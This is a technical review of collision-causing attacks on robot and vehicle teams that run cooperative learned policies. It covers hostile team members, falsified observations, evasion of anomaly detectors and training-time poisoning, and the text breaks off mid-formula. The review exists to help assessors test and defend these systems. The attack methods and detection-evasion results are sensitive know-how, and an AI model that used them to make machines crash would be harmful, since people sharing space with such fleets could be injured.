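# Collision-causing adversaries in robot and vehicle teams that run cooperative learned policies

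## How learned teams cooperate and where an adversary can enter

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a team of machines to act together by trial and error. Researchers apply it to automated vehicles at merges, junctions and roundabouts, to warehouse robots and to groups of drones. A collision-causing adversary is someone who tries to make team members hit one another, or hit nearby people or objects, by exploiting how the team learned to cooperate.

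The discussion uses one small example throughout. Four warehouse robots approach a junction from the north, east, south and west. Each has to drive straight across, but the junction has room for only one robot at a time.

### How the robots learn to take turns

Several times a second, each robot receives an observation consisting of its own position and speed, the distances its sensors measure, and any messages from the other three. Its policy is the rule that turns this observation into an action, such as accelerating, holding speed or braking. In practice the policy is a neural network, whose adjustable numbers are called parameters. During training, the robots act in a simulator, which returns a score called the reward after each step. The training program then adjusts the parameters to make actions that led to a high total reward more likely.

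The learning is cooperative because all four robots receive the same score, the team reward. A robot that brakes to let another pass gets the same reward as the one that passes. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026) point out in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that a shared score makes it hard to tell which team member's action helped.

Memory also matters because no robot sees the whole junction. The north robot may have glimpsed the west robot before a shelf hid it. As Amato explains in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024), a policy that reacts only to the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than one that uses the history of observations.

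Engineers usually give the team more information in training than it will have on the warehouse floor. This is called centralised training with decentralised execution, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as the dominant approach to cooperative teams. A common version adds a critic, a second network that uses the full state of the simulated junction to estimate how much reward the team can still collect. The training algorithm uses those estimates to adjust each robot's policy. After training, the engineers drop the critic, and each robot acts on its own observations, plus messages if the design includes them. The survey *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025) recommends this approach for automated vehicles, drones and robot swarms, whose members see only part of a changing scene. Under this arrangement, nothing compares the four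 robots' intended actions at work before they carry them out.

### The constrained Markov game

Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, write the learning problem as a constrained Markov game:

G = ⟨N, S, A, p, ρ₀, γ, R, C, c⟩

- N = {1, …, n} is the set of members. At the junction, n = 4.
- S is the set of states. One state fixes the position and speed of every robot.
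- A = A¹ × … × Aⁿ is the set of joint actions. A joint action **a** = (a¹, …, aⁿ) holds one action for each member.
- p(s′ | s, **a**) is the probability that joint action **a** in state s leads to state s′, and ρ₀ is the distribution of starting states.
- R(s, **a**) is the team reward, and γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, makes later rewards and costs count for less.
- Cⁱ(s, **a**) ≥ 0 is the safety cost of member i, and cⁱ is the limit on it.

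Training looks for the joint policy π that maximises

E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, **a**ₜ) ]

while keeping, for every member i,

E[ Σₜ γᵗ Cⁱ(sₜ, **a**ₜ) ] ≤ cⁱ.

The team aims to collect as much reward as possible on average while keeping each member's average safety cost within its limit. For the junction, Cⁱ is 1 whenever robot i's outline overlaps another robot's, and 0 otherwise. *Beyond Safety Filtering* (Xu and Alrifaee, 2026) uses the same overlap test to define a collision between vehicles at a simulated four-way junction.

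Other versions use a single cost for the whole team. *SafeDiSTL* (2026) does this with one budget per episode (a single run from start to finish). *Dual-Quadruped Collaborative Transportation in Narrow Environments via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a shared reward and a shared cost for two four-legged robots carrying a load. A shared cost can hide the fact that one robot is involved in most of the crashes, so an assessor should ask for each robot's cost.

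The limit applies to an average, so it still permits some collisions. If each collision adds a cost of 1, and ignoring discounting, a limit of 0.01 allows each robot about one collision in a hundred runs. The average also covers only the situations that arose in training, and in ordinary training all four robots follow the learned policy. A team can therefore meet its limit without any assurance about how it will perform when one robot works against the others.

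### Why a high score can include crashes

Many teams have no separate safety cost. Their designers instead subtract a collision penalty from the reward, and the balance between safety and performance is learned in training. Xu and Alrifaee's total score, for example, adds 1 each time a vehicle reaches its exit, subtracts 1 each time a vehicle collides, and subtracts a little for harsh driving. If a cautious policy gets 100 vehicles through the junction in an hour without a crash, and a bolder one gets 130 through with 20 collision penalties, they score 100 and 110 before any deduction for harsh driving. Training to maximise this score would therefore favour the bolder policy despite its crashes.

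A heavier collision penalty shifts the trade-off between avoiding collisions and saving time, but does not remove it. *Finding the Weakest Link* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2026) uses simulated junctions where the team loses 10 points for each collision and 0.01 for each time step that a vehicle spends in the system. A habit that causes one extra collision in a thousand runs therefore lowers the score by an average of 0.01 points per run, as much as one vehicle waiting for one step. If that habit is cutting a corner and it saves two steps per run, the average score rises despite the extra collisions.

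Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026) point out in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* that collision penalties reduce collisions but do not rule them out. They add that learned driving policies perform worse on road layouts absent from training and when transferred from simulation to real vehicles.

A team can have collisions without an adversary. Gross and colleagues define a coordination failure as one caused by incompatible choices, even though each member takes the action it estimates to be best. At the junction, the north and east robots both estimate that going is best, and they collide in the middle. The assessor therefore needs the team's collision rate without interference, since any effect of an attack adds to it.

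### Habits, and what happens when a policy stops changing

Once deployed, the robots choose separately. The joint policy is a product of individual ones,

π(**a** | s) = Πᵢ πⁱ(aⁱ | oⁱ),

where oⁱ is what robot i observes. If the north and east robots each entered the junction with probability one half, both would enter in a quarter of their meetings. Training gets rid of such clashes by settling on a habit, for example that the robot from the north goes first and the robot from the east brakes. The opposite order would work just as well. Which one the team ends up with can depend on accidents of the training run.

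Agents that learn by playing with copies of themselves commit to arbitrary conventions and struggle with unfamiliar partners, according to *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026). *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) traces the best-known demonstration to Hanabi, a cooperative card game, in which policies that score well together fail with partners from a separate training run. Results from a card game can't be used to estimate braking distances, but the same mechanism should operate at a junction, where it has a physical consequence. The north robot never misbehaves in training, so an east robot that slows down in case it does loses a little reward in every ordinary run and gains nothing. Training therefore pushes the east robot to drop that caution.

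Coordination also depends on agents perceiving the scene the same way. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2025) describes two agents that fail to intercept the same moving target because each perceives it in a different place. Two robots that disagree about which is nearer the junction can also fail to coordinate, even if both apply the right-of-way habit perfectly.

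Zhu and colleagues argue that training with an explicit safety cost can introduce its own weakness, because members that coordinate to stay within shared safety limits become more predictable. They also describe an opposing effect, cooperative resistance, in which healthy members can act to offset the danger that a compromised one creates. They prove that, at the edge of the safety limit, a compensating action exists for small disturbances, provided the healthy members' actions affect the cost at all. They do not prove that a trained policy will take that action, or that a heavy robot can brake hard enough to carry it out.

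Operators then usually freeze the policy, so that its parameters no longer change in use. Liu (2023), in *The Security and Robustness of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning (MARL) Algorithms*, describes this as standard practice for safety-critical systems: engineers validate a model and freeze it so that further training cannot introduce new faults. The same step simplifies the adversary's task. Suppose the adversary controls robot m. While the other three were still learning, their responses would shift as it experimented. Once they are frozen, their behaviour is just another part of the environment, and the game shrinks to an ordinary problem with one decision-maker:

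pᵐ(s′ | s, aᵐ) = Σ π⁻ᵐ(a⁻ᵐ | s) · p(s′ | s, aᵐ, a⁻ᵐ),

where the sum runs over the joint actions a⁻ᵐ of the other robots and π⁻ᵐ is their combined policy. (If the policies use memory, the state has to include it.) Standard single-agent reinforcement learning can then search for the movements that do the most harm, and whatever it finds keeps working until someone changes the policy.

Letting the robots keep learning during operation would not be a safe alternative to freezing their policies. Standen, Kim and Szabo (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on learned agents, warn that an adversary can poison the data used for such learning. Freezing also helps the defender, who can study the policy before release and rely on the results afterwards because the policy does not change.

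### Where an adversary can get in

How serious an entry point is depends on what the adversary must be able to access and what the adversary must know. A white-box attacker knows the policy's structure and parameters, and often more, while a black-box attacker knows neither and works from what it can observe or guess.

| Entry point | Access needed | Knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile member | Control of one robot's movements, for instance through its command link | White-box: the policies, the reward and how the robots move. Black-box: recordings of the team at work, from which to build imitations of its policies |
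| Outsider moving nearby | Physical presence at the junction, with no access to the team's hardware or network | White-box or black-box. A black-box adversary needs chances to practise against the policy or a copy |
| Observation attack | A way to alter readings before they reach the policy, or to deceive the sensor from outside | White-box at one extreme. At the other, only the number of members and the size and range of their observations |
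| Message attack | To alter messages, a position between sender and receiver. To invent them, a channel that members accept. To block them, a way to interrupt the link | White-box for the most precisely aimed changes; black-box versions exist. Plain blocking needs no knowledge of the policy |
| Training-time attack | A way to change the rewards, the simulator, or the observations and actions used in training | White-box and black-box versions exist |

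A hostile team member and an outsider both do harm purely by moving, but the team responds to them differently. The other three robots treat the north robot as a partner and leave it only the room a partner needs. Their response to a stranger's cart depends on whether their training included strangers. In their 2023 survey, Standen and colleagues judged attack through movement alone to be the most feasible of the routes they studied, but also the most difficult and least effective. They based this largely on simulated games and control tasks that measured lost reward, so it should not reassure anyone whose robots share an aisle with the public.

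Observation and message attacks overlap, because a policy often receives messages as part of its observation. For defence, the important difference is where the adversary needs access. An altered message carries a trusted sender's name, while an invented one may come from a source that the receiver can learn to reject. The survey notes that people may not be able to understand messages in a protocol the team has learned for itself, so an operator reading the traffic could miss a change.

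Training-time attacks happen before the robots are deployed. Andam and colleagues observe that interfering with training is not always feasible. Where it is feasible, freezing the learned policy hurts the defender because it preserves the behaviour the attacker planted. Tests will not reveal that behaviour unless they present its trigger.

Keeping the policy's parameters secret gives only partial protection. Five of the eight earlier attacks that Andam and colleagues compare with their own assume knowledge of the policy, but their own attacks don't need it. One of their adversaries can read and disturb observations but can't see actions, and a weaker one can only inject disturbances. Both adversaries impaired teams in simulated foraging, warehouse and combat tasks. Some developers also give every team member the same network, as Gross and colleagues do in one of their two training schemes,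 so a single stolen robot contains the entire team's policy.

The label "white-box" covers attacks that require very different levels of access. Zhu and colleagues assume access to the critic as well as the policies. Developers drop the critic before deployment, so a stolen robot would not normally contain it, and the adversary would need the developer's training files or a substitute critic built from recordings. Assessors who read that a team withstood a white-box attack may want to check which components the attacker could access.

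### Slowing the team, stopping it, or making it crash

An adversary at the junction may try to lower the team's performance by making the robots hesitate, so that fewer get across. It may also try to stop the team by making all four robots wait for one another, or to cause a collision. A method that achieves one of these outcomes can fail at another. For example, a robot that the others avoid can block an aisle without causing a collision.

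Most published attacks are designed to lower performance, and their success is measured by the drop. Standen and colleagues' 2023 survey, which covers attacks on single agents as well as teams, cites 27 works with aims defined by reward and only four that try to steer an agent into a particular state, a category that would include crashes. Zhu and colleagues found in 2026 that existing attacks on learned teams mainly target accumulated reward and do not explicitly seek safety violations. Gross and colleagues likewise describe earlier robustness testing as disturbing observations or actions to degrade performance.

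A fall in reward is therefore poor evidence of danger. Under the scoring in *Finding the Weakest Link*, a loss of 10 points could mean one crash or a thousand extra vehicle-steps of waiting. Standen and colleagues count collisions separately, which makes it possible to distinguish crashes from delays. In their small simulated junction, one message attack on a team with a learned protocol slowed the vehicles and lowered the average score from −1.85 to −2.25, but the average number of collisions stayed at 0.0. Attacks on teams that shared their raw observations did cause collisions in the same study.

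A steady reward does not show that a team is safe. In simulation, Zhu and colleagues used false observations to raise the safety cost of several trained teams while the team reward stayed at or above its usual level. A monitor that tracks only how many robots cross a junction would miss such an attack.

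## Finding failures caused by a hostile member's movements

Suppose an adversary controls only the north robot. It can't tamper with the other three robots' sensor data or send them false messages, so it can affect them only by how it drives. Because the other robots run frozen policies, the adversary can practise against them as it would against any fixed environment. A developer can search for the same collision-causing movements in a simulator first.

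### The search as a learning problem

The tester hands control of robot m to a new learner and leaves the other policies as they are. The learner looks for the policy πᵐ that maximises

E[ Σₜ γᵗ rᵐ(sₜ, **a**ₜ) ],

where the teammates' actions in **a**ₜ come from their frozen policies and rᵐ is a score that the tester chooses. That choice determines which failures the search turns up:

- With rᵐ = −R, the learner tries to lower the team reward. At the junction it might do so by blocking the way.
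- With rᵐ equal to the sum of Cⁱ over the other members, it tries to raise their safety cost. This sum includes crashes with robot m itself, so the learner may simply ram its teammates.
- If rᵐ counts only overlaps between two other members, the learner has to make its teammates hit each other.

An adversary that rams the other robots mostly tests whether they can get out of the way in time. An adversary scored only on crashes between the other robots tests whether they still coordinate safely with one another when a team member misbehaves. A team can pass one test and fail the other, so an assessor needs to know which score the test adversary maximised.

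Trying every sequence of movements is impractical. With three possible actions at each of 20 decisions, the north robot has about 3.5 billion sequences to choose from, and the effect of each depends on how three teammates respond. Reinforcement learning needs far fewer runs because it concentrates on behaviour that has already scored well, but it may miss the worst case. A collision found this way shows that the simulated team can fail, but finding none may only mean that the learner trained too briefly or had a poorly chosen score.

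The method came from competitive games. AIhub's *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* (2020) describes adversaries trained against a fixed opponent in contests between simulated humanoid robots. Each adversary could change what its opponent saw only by moving its own body. The article notes that an opponent would be safe from such an adversary if it played a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy.

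That reassurance holds for games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, but not for cooperative teams. When a team is in equilibrium, no member can raise the team reward by changing only its own policy, but equilibrium does not limit how far a member can lower it.

### Accurate readings that training never covered

A policy network produces an action for any observation, but training has tuned those actions only for observations like the ones in the simulator. Researchers call an observation unlike those in training "off-distribution". In ordinary cooperative training, the north robot always followed the learned policy. Because the other three robots observe it, it can create off-distribution observations for all of them just by driving oddly.

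Suppose the robots always cross the junction in the order north, east, south, west. The east robot waits until the north robot has cleared the junction. The south robot has learned to set off a fixed time after the north robot arrives at the edge, which in training always left enough time for both the north and east robots to cross. If the north robot waits at the edge and crosses late, the east robot crosses late too. The south robot still leaves at its usual time and collides with the east robot in the middle of the junction.

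Every sensor reading in this example is accurate, and the north robot has sent no false message, so a check for faulty data would find nothing wrong. The failure comes from a cue that was reliable only while the north robot cooperated.

Liu expresses the idea as a quantity for the hostile member to maximise:

Σₜ KL( p(a⁻ᵐ | aᵐₜ, sₜ) ‖ p(a⁻ᵐ | a\*ᵐₜ, sₜ) ).

Here aᵐ is the action robot m's own policy would choose, a\*ᵐ is the hostile action that replaces it, and a⁻ᵐ is the teammates' responses. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the teammates would respond identically to both actions and grows as their responses differ more.

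A large divergence shows that the teammates react strongly, but the reaction may be the right one. For example, if the north robot swerves and the east robot brakes hard to avoid a collision, the divergence is large even though no robots collide. A tester looking for collisions should count them directly and use divergence at most to guide the search.

### One hostile member in simulated teams

Liu attacked teams that had trained with two widely used algorithms, MADDPG and QMIX. MADDPG gives each member its own policy, with a critic that receives every member's observations and actions during training. QMIX trains the members by combining their separate estimates of future reward into one estimate for the team. Liu ran all the attacks in simulation, with one member under hostile control. *Weaponizing Actions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, McCalmon and colleagues, 2023) is a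 peer-reviewed account of the same experiments.

Liu tested white-box and black-box adversaries. The black-box adversary used recordings of the team to infer a reward that would explain the controlled member's behaviour and to train imitations of its teammates. Operators may therefore want to treat detailed movement logs as sensitive.

Liu compared four ways of choosing the hostile actions:

- The random attack replaced the member's actions at randomly chosen steps.
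- The strategically timed attack intervened only when the member's own policy strongly preferred one action, a sign that the moment mattered.
- The counterfactual attack trained a new policy to maximise the divergence in teammates' responses over several steps.
- The zero-sum attack trained a new policy to minimise the team reward.

The strategically timed attack reportedly reduced team reward by 33% to 89.6% across the three simulated worlds. The table also shows the team's task performance when the white-box version of this attack controlled the member for a quarter of the steps.

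| Simulated world | Drop in team reward, white-box / black-box | Task result without attack | Task result with a quarter of steps attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative navigation (MADDPG): three members spread out to cover three landmarks | 33.1% / 33.0% | 1.611 landmarks covered | 1.308 landmarks covered |
| Physical deception (MADDPG): two members reach a target while misleading an opponent about where it is | 86.6% / 85% | 0.163 average distance to the target | 0.418 average distance to the target |
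| StarCraft II, a strategy game (QMIX): three soldiers fight three enemies | 84% / 89.6% | 95.5% of battles won | 18% of battles won |

The black-box figures are close to the white-box ones, and slightly worse for the team in StarCraft. However, Liu and colleagues suspect the counterfactual attack suffered because its imitations of the teammates were inaccurate in situations the recordings didn't cover, and those errors built up from step to step. Black-box methods have this weakness because recordings of normal work contain few examples of how teammates respond to strange behaviour, which is what such an adversary most needs to predict.

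Replays showed how movement alone could mislead a teammate. In cooperative navigation, the hostile member left its landmark just before a teammate reached another one. The teammate then stopped between the two empty landmarks for the rest of the episode. In StarCraft, the hostile member sometimes drew a teammate into starting a fight and then ran away.

A stalled teammate is a task failure, and at a junction it would cause a queue. The experiments did not count collisions under attack, so they do not show whether any of the four attacks made crashes more common.

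Liu counted collisions separately, in training runs with no adversary. Teams that had learned to cover the landmarks as well as expected still collided often, because their reward did not include the added safety cost. Liu also proposes the search for collisions described above, training one member to maximise safety cost while the others stay fixed, but leaves the experiments to later work. There, the resulting policy would serve as an example of what cautious members should avoid.

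### Steering teammates towards a joint failure

An adversary can change its teammates' behavior more easily than it can make them fail together. At the junction, getting the east robot to set off early does no harm if the south robot waits. The two crash only if they enter at the same time, so an effective adversary has to coordinate its influence on them. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) designed a method for this, called AMI, in *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence*.

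AMI requires control of one team member. The experiments always used the first member rather than selecting one for its influence. The attacker does not need the teammates' parameters or any way to alter their observations. The hostile policy first trains in a simulator with access to the full state. Its parameters are then frozen, and it acts only on what the hostile member observes. The AMI paper describes the attack as black-box, but it still requires a simulator in which the adversary can train against the team.

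The method starts from mutual information, a standard measure of how closely two quantities are linked. Between the hostile member's action now and teammate i's action at the next step, it is

I(aᵐₜ ; aⁱₜ₊₁) = H(aⁱₜ₊₁) − H(aⁱₜ₊₁ | aᵐₜ),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and both terms also take account of the current state and the teammates' current actions. Mutual information is high when knowing the hostile member's action makes the teammate's next action easier to predict.

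Mutual information is a flawed score for an attack because it is symmetric. The hostile member can raise it by adapting to its teammates instead of influencing them. If the north robot brakes whenever the east robot is about to go, its braking predicts the east robot's behaviour without changing it. Since the teammates' policies are frozen and the hostile policy isn't, adapting to them is the easier way to raise the score. AMI therefore drops the second term, which rewards this adaptation, and keeps the first as its measure of one-way influence.

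On its own, the remaining term rewards making teammates' actions as unpredictable as possible. AMI replaces that aim with a specific target for each teammate. A second learner, which sees the whole simulated state, proposes the action that each teammate should take next to bring about the worst long-term result for the team. It learns these targets by trial and error alongside the hostile policy, and it takes no part once the attack leaves the simulator. The hostile member's score becomes

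rᵐ = r⁰ + λI,

where r⁰ rewards the basic goal of the attack, I now measures how closely the teammates' predicted actions match their targets, and λ sets the balance between the two.

Li and colleagues removed the two additions one at a time in two simulated tasks and found that both helped. In one task, a version that kept the two-way measure did worse than an ordinary adversary with no influence term. Rewarding an adversary for being closely linked to its teammates could therefore weaken the test.

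AMI beat the competing attacks in 10 of 12 simulated tasks. Six of the tasks were StarCraft battles. In the other six, the members were joints of a single simulated body, which has little in common with a vehicle fleet. In one StarCraft battle, the hostile member's influence split its teammates into groups that reached the enemy at different times and then spread their fire instead of concentrating on one target. The change in arrival times matters for robots that share space, because a team may rely on timing to keep its members apart.

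### The experiment with ten robots

Li and colleagues also tested AMI on hardware, in what they believe was the first real-world evaluation of this kind of attack. They used ten e-puck2 robots, which are small, wheeled and made for research and teaching, in an indoor arena. The robots started in scattered positions and had to gather. The hostile policy and the team's policies all came from a simulator and stayed fixed during the trials.

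One of the ten robots was hostile. Its reward rose with the distances between the robots, so it was rewarded for keeping them from gathering. The researchers ran ten trials of AMI on real robots and ten of each of four earlier attack methods. On average, the adversary's reward was 5.43 points higher with AMI than with the best earlier method, and AMI's advantage over each of the four was statistically significant (p < 0.05).

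The final positions are easier to interpret than the score. Under the earlier methods, the hostile robot moved away and the others gathered as usual. Under AMI, one of the other robots joined the hostile one instead of the main group.

The experiment shows that a hostile policy trained in simulation can use movement alone to change where a real teammate goes. The researchers did not measure collisions, and an adversary that gains by spreading robots out has no particular reason to cause them. An assessor can take the result as evidence that this kind of influence carries over from simulation to hardware, but not as evidence of how often it would cause crashes among faster or heavier robots.

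### Hostile influence or a missing teammate

When an adversary takes over a team member, the team also loses that member's help. Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) object in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the AMI study doesn't establish whether the adversary's actions or this loss of help causes the failures. In their own experiments, making a single member act at random was enough to sharply raise a cooperative team's failure rate.

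Liu's results give some support to this objection. In cooperative navigation, the team covered 1.611 landmarks without an attack. If each member contributed equally, losing one would leave about 1.07. With one member under white-box hostile control at every step, coverage fell to 0.489 under the counterfactual attack, more harm than the member's absence would explain. But coverage also fell to 0.502 under the random attack, so erratic behaviour was enough to cause nearly all the damage.

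The trained adversary had a clear advantage only when it acted less often. When a quarter of the steps were under hostile control, the random attack left 1.311 landmarks covered and the counterfactual attack left 1.007. Careful planning seems to matter most when an adversary has to behave normally much of the time, perhaps to avoid notice.

The robot experiment partly answers the objection. The hostile robot abandoned the group under every method, so the team lost its help each time, but it drew another robot away only under AMI. In the simulated AMI tasks, the loss of a teammate is harder to rule out as the cause, because a battle is harder to win with one fighter fewer. To separate the two effects, a tester can compare three conditions from the same starting positions: the normal team, a team in which one member stands still or moves at random, and a team with a trained hostile member.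 If the last two produce similar collision rates, the team's main weakness is that it cannot cope with a faulty member, and ordinary breakdowns will probably cause trouble too.

Peng and colleagues avoided the problem by using hostile cars from outside the team, so the team did not lose any member's help. In a simulated highway scenario, three hostile cars shared the road with three cars running learned policies and two other vehicles. The success rate of the three attacked cars fell from 100% to 12%. At a simulated junction with three hostile cars and one car running a learned policy, the success rate fell from 72% to 28%.

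The hostile cars could not see the full state or the victims' reward, so they learned from what they observed nearby and whether the victims completed their task. They were rewarded for both damage and delay, and the success rate does not show how many failures were crashes. Extra traffic can also make driving harder, so the fairest comparison would replace the hostile cars with three ordinary ones.

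### Several hostile members working together

*Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that when training includes attacks on a single member, the other members can learn to counteract them. It proposes an attack that disrupts one member and then those that respond. At the junction, the adversary would disturb the north robot and then the east robot, whose braking would otherwise have prevented a crash. Zhu and colleagues' cooperative resistance, in which healthy members offset a danger, depends on those members remaining free to act.

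Niu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *CAMA*, studied hostile members that cooperate through their own movements. They placed two, three or four of them in simulated StarCraft teams whose other members ran frozen policies. In all three versions of the attack, the hostile members pool what they observe, so each can act on more of the scene than it sees itself. The versions differ in how the members divide the work:

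- In the collective version, every hostile member attacks at every step.
- In the disguised version, they all follow the normal policy until a learned estimate indicates that an attack would be worthwhile, and then they all attack together.
- In the spied version, each member gets its own estimate. Those with a low value behave normally and pass on what they see, while those with a high value attack. The paper calls these roles collectors and executors, and a member can switch between them from one step to the next.

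The collective version did the most harm. Coordination raised its adversary reward by about 0.07% to 6.5% over the strongest competing method with the same number of hostile members acting independently. The study did not test a single hostile member, so it does not measure how much more harm a colluding group does than one attacker.

The number of hostile members made more difference than coordination did. In the collective version, increasing the number of hostile members from two to four raised the adversary reward by 11% to 25%, depending on the map. Part of that increase may reflect the team having two fewer useful members. Adding attackers did not always help when they acted independently. On one map, the reward for uncoordinated AMI attackers fell from 18.28 with three to 17.64 with four.

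The other two versions were harder to notice but had less impact. Niu and colleagues counted the alarms per time step from a detector that flags unusual actions by team members. With three hostile members on one map, the collective version caused 1.28 alarms per step, the disguised version 1.00 and the spied version 0.96. No competing method caused fewer than 1.45. The spied version also had the lowest adversary reward of the three, at 13.95 against 15.58 for the collective version, and several uncoordinated attacks did more harm. With two hostile members on the same map, one uncoordinated attack set off fewer alarms than the spied version.

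The most relevant finding for robot teams is that hostile members can follow the normal policy most of the time and still do substantial harm. A test in which the adversary misbehaves constantly would miss this behavior. The StarCraft results can't be used to estimate how many collisions it would cause, because the adversary's reward measured success in battle.

### Collisions on real hardware

No published experiment appears to show a hostile member causing collisions in a physical team that runs cooperative learned policies. A few hardware studies are similar, but each differs in an important way.

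*Learning cooperative strategies for drone swarms using multi-agent reinforcement learning* studies an evading drone that has to reach a goal defended by a team of more capable drones. With the help of an ally, the evader learns to lead its pursuers into colliding with each other instead of intercepting it. The researchers demonstrated the learned policy on hardware. The evader and its ally are opponents, however, so the pursuers have no reason to trust them as teammates. The study still supports the idea that movement alone can turn a group's coordinated response against it.

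False data has also led to crashes in groups of robots. *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (2026) describes how false satellite positions can push one drone off course so that other members of its swarm collide, while the misled drone avoids a crash. The attacker falsifies only sensor data, but the other drones respond to a real change in their neighbour's position. The paper attributes the weakness to the design of the swarm control algorithms. *Automated Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Multi-Robot Navigation Systems* found that a single piece of false data could cause collisions under two collision-avoidance methods. The study used two simulators and small Crazyflie drones.

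The table compares the experiments in which the adversary acted only through movement. None of them involved a fielded fleet.

| Work | Hostile party | Where | What the researchers measured | Collisions under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu; Liu and colleagues | One team member | Simulation | Team reward and task failure: landmarks covered, distance to target, battles won | Not counted |
| Li and colleagues, 12 tasks | One team member | Simulation | Adversary's reward, based on battle losses or reduced speed | Not counted |
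| Li and colleagues, gathering task | One of ten robots | Simulation and laboratory hardware | Adversary's reward, based on distances between robots | Not counted |
| Peng and colleagues, driving tasks | Three outside cars | Simulation | Task failure: success rate of the attacked cars | Not separated from other failures |
| Niu and colleagues | Two to four team members | Simulation | Adversary's reward and detector alarms | Not counted |
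| *Learning cooperative strategies for drone swarms using multi-agent reinforcement learning* | Opposing drones | Policy demonstrated on hardware | Whether evaders could get past pursuers by provoking collisions | Collisions between pursuers were the aim |

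## Finding failures caused by false readings, false messages and tampered training

To harm a team through a hostile member's movements, an adversary has to take control of that member. False data can cause a collision without that control. If the north robot's sensor data place the east robot two metres further from the junction than it is, the north robot may drive in front of it while following its own learned policy.

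In an observation attack of this kind, an affected member i draws its action from

πⁱ(aⁱ | oⁱ + δⁱ), with every entry of δⁱ between −ε and ε,

where oⁱ is the true observation and δⁱ is the alteration. The limit ε is part of the attack budget, along with the number of members the adversary can reach. Developers usually rescale readings before the policy receives them. If a rescaled reading runs from −1 to 1, an ε of 0.1 allows an error of 5% of its range.

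### Altering one member's readings

Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020) describe *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* as the first study of attacks on cooperative learned teams. They examined whether false readings could do as much harm as direct control by attacking one of five simulated StarCraft fighters trained with QMIX. They first used reinforcement learning to find which of that fighter's actions would harm the team most. They then searched for small changes to the 96 numbers in its observation that would make its own policy choose those actions. The first step required only querying the policy and the game, but the second used the fighter's parameters.

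Direct control of the fighter lowered the team reward by 10.65 from its normal level of 20. Altered readings lowered it by 10.62, and the team's win rate fell from 98.9% to zero. Protecting a robot's command link is therefore not enough if someone can still reach its sensor data.

However, random actions were enough to cause most of the damage. When the fighter acted at random, the reward fell by 8.9 and the team won 3.4% of its games. Under the trained attack, the fighter usually walked away and hid until its teammates were nearly beaten. As in some hostile-member experiments, much of the loss may come from the team having one fewer useful fighter.

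Lin and colleagues also found that changing an action does not necessarily cause harm. When a simple method altered the readings without aiming for a particular action, the team won 28.7% of its games, more than it won with a fighter acting at random. A tester who counts how often false readings change a robot's action may therefore misjudge the danger.

### Attacks with little or no access to the policy

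An adversary at a warehouse is unlikely to have the robots' parameters. Andam and colleagues tested two attacks that need much less information in 22 simulated tasks, of which ten involved foraging, six warehouse work and six StarCraft combat.

Their first attack, Misalign, requires the ability to read and alter the members' observations. It exploits the fact that teammates' observations overlap. If the north robot measures three metres to the east robot, the east robot should measure about three metres to the north robot. The adversary trains a network f to predict each member's observation from the others', with the average error

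L = (1/n) Σᵢ ‖f(o⁻ⁱ) − oⁱ‖².

It then searches for alterations within the budget that maximize this error, so that the members' views of the scene no longer match.

Observations from as few as 1,000 steps were enough to train the network. A team making five decisions a second would produce that many steps in under four minutes, so keeping recordings short would offer little protection if they contain every member's observations.

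The second attack, Hadamard, adds a prepared pattern of errors to each member's readings without using any observations. The patterns for any two members i and j are orthogonal (δⁱ · δʲ = 0). For two robots chasing the same target, this would mean shifting the target's apparent position sideways for one robot and forwards for the other.

How well the two attacks worked depended on the task:

- In the warehouse tasks, both came close to an attack that also used recordings of the robots' actions to imitate their policies, except in one task. Misalign became more effective as the robots' field of view widened, because their observations had more in common.
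- In six of the ten foraging tasks, at least one of the two attacks did as much harm as the imitation attack, or more.
- In two of the six StarCraft tasks, Misalign came close to a white-box attack. Hadamard was barely better than random noise in three of them.

Andam and colleagues measured reward and, for the foraging tasks, completion time. Misalign usually made these tasks take longer, by as much as 286%, although a few small alterations shortened them slightly. These results support the view that an adversary with little access can delay a team. The study did not count collisions, so it leaves open whether the same adversary could make members crash.

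The choice of member also matters. *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that alters one member's observation at each step but can switch to a different member at the next. In eight simulated tasks, it lowered performance more than four other attacks in almost every setting, and its alterations were the hardest to detect. A limit of "one member" can therefore mean the same member throughout or one member at a time, and the second would let an adversary affect all four robots at the junction within a second.

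Chen and colleagues describe their setting as strictly black-box because the adversary never sees the policies' parameters. But the adversary does need recordings of observations and actions, and it must control members' actions while it prepares the attack. Few outsiders could do this with a real fleet, unless they could obtain a good simulator and a copy of the team.

### How MinMax allows for the healthy members' response

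Zhu and colleagues built an attack called MinMax that tries to raise the safety cost directly. It alters the observations of some randomly chosen members and accounts for the others' attempts to prevent harm.

Suppose false readings could make the north robot either creep forward or cut across the junction. Creeping forward would add an expected safety cost of 5 if the other robots carried on as usual, but only 1 if the east robot braked. Cutting across would add 4 if the others carried on and 3 if they made their best response. An attack that ignored the other robots' response would make the north robot creep forward, whereas MinMax would make it cut across.

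In symbols, MinMax looks for the actions

**a**\*_M = arg max over **a**_M of [ min over ν of Q_c(s, **a**_M, **a**_U + ν) ].

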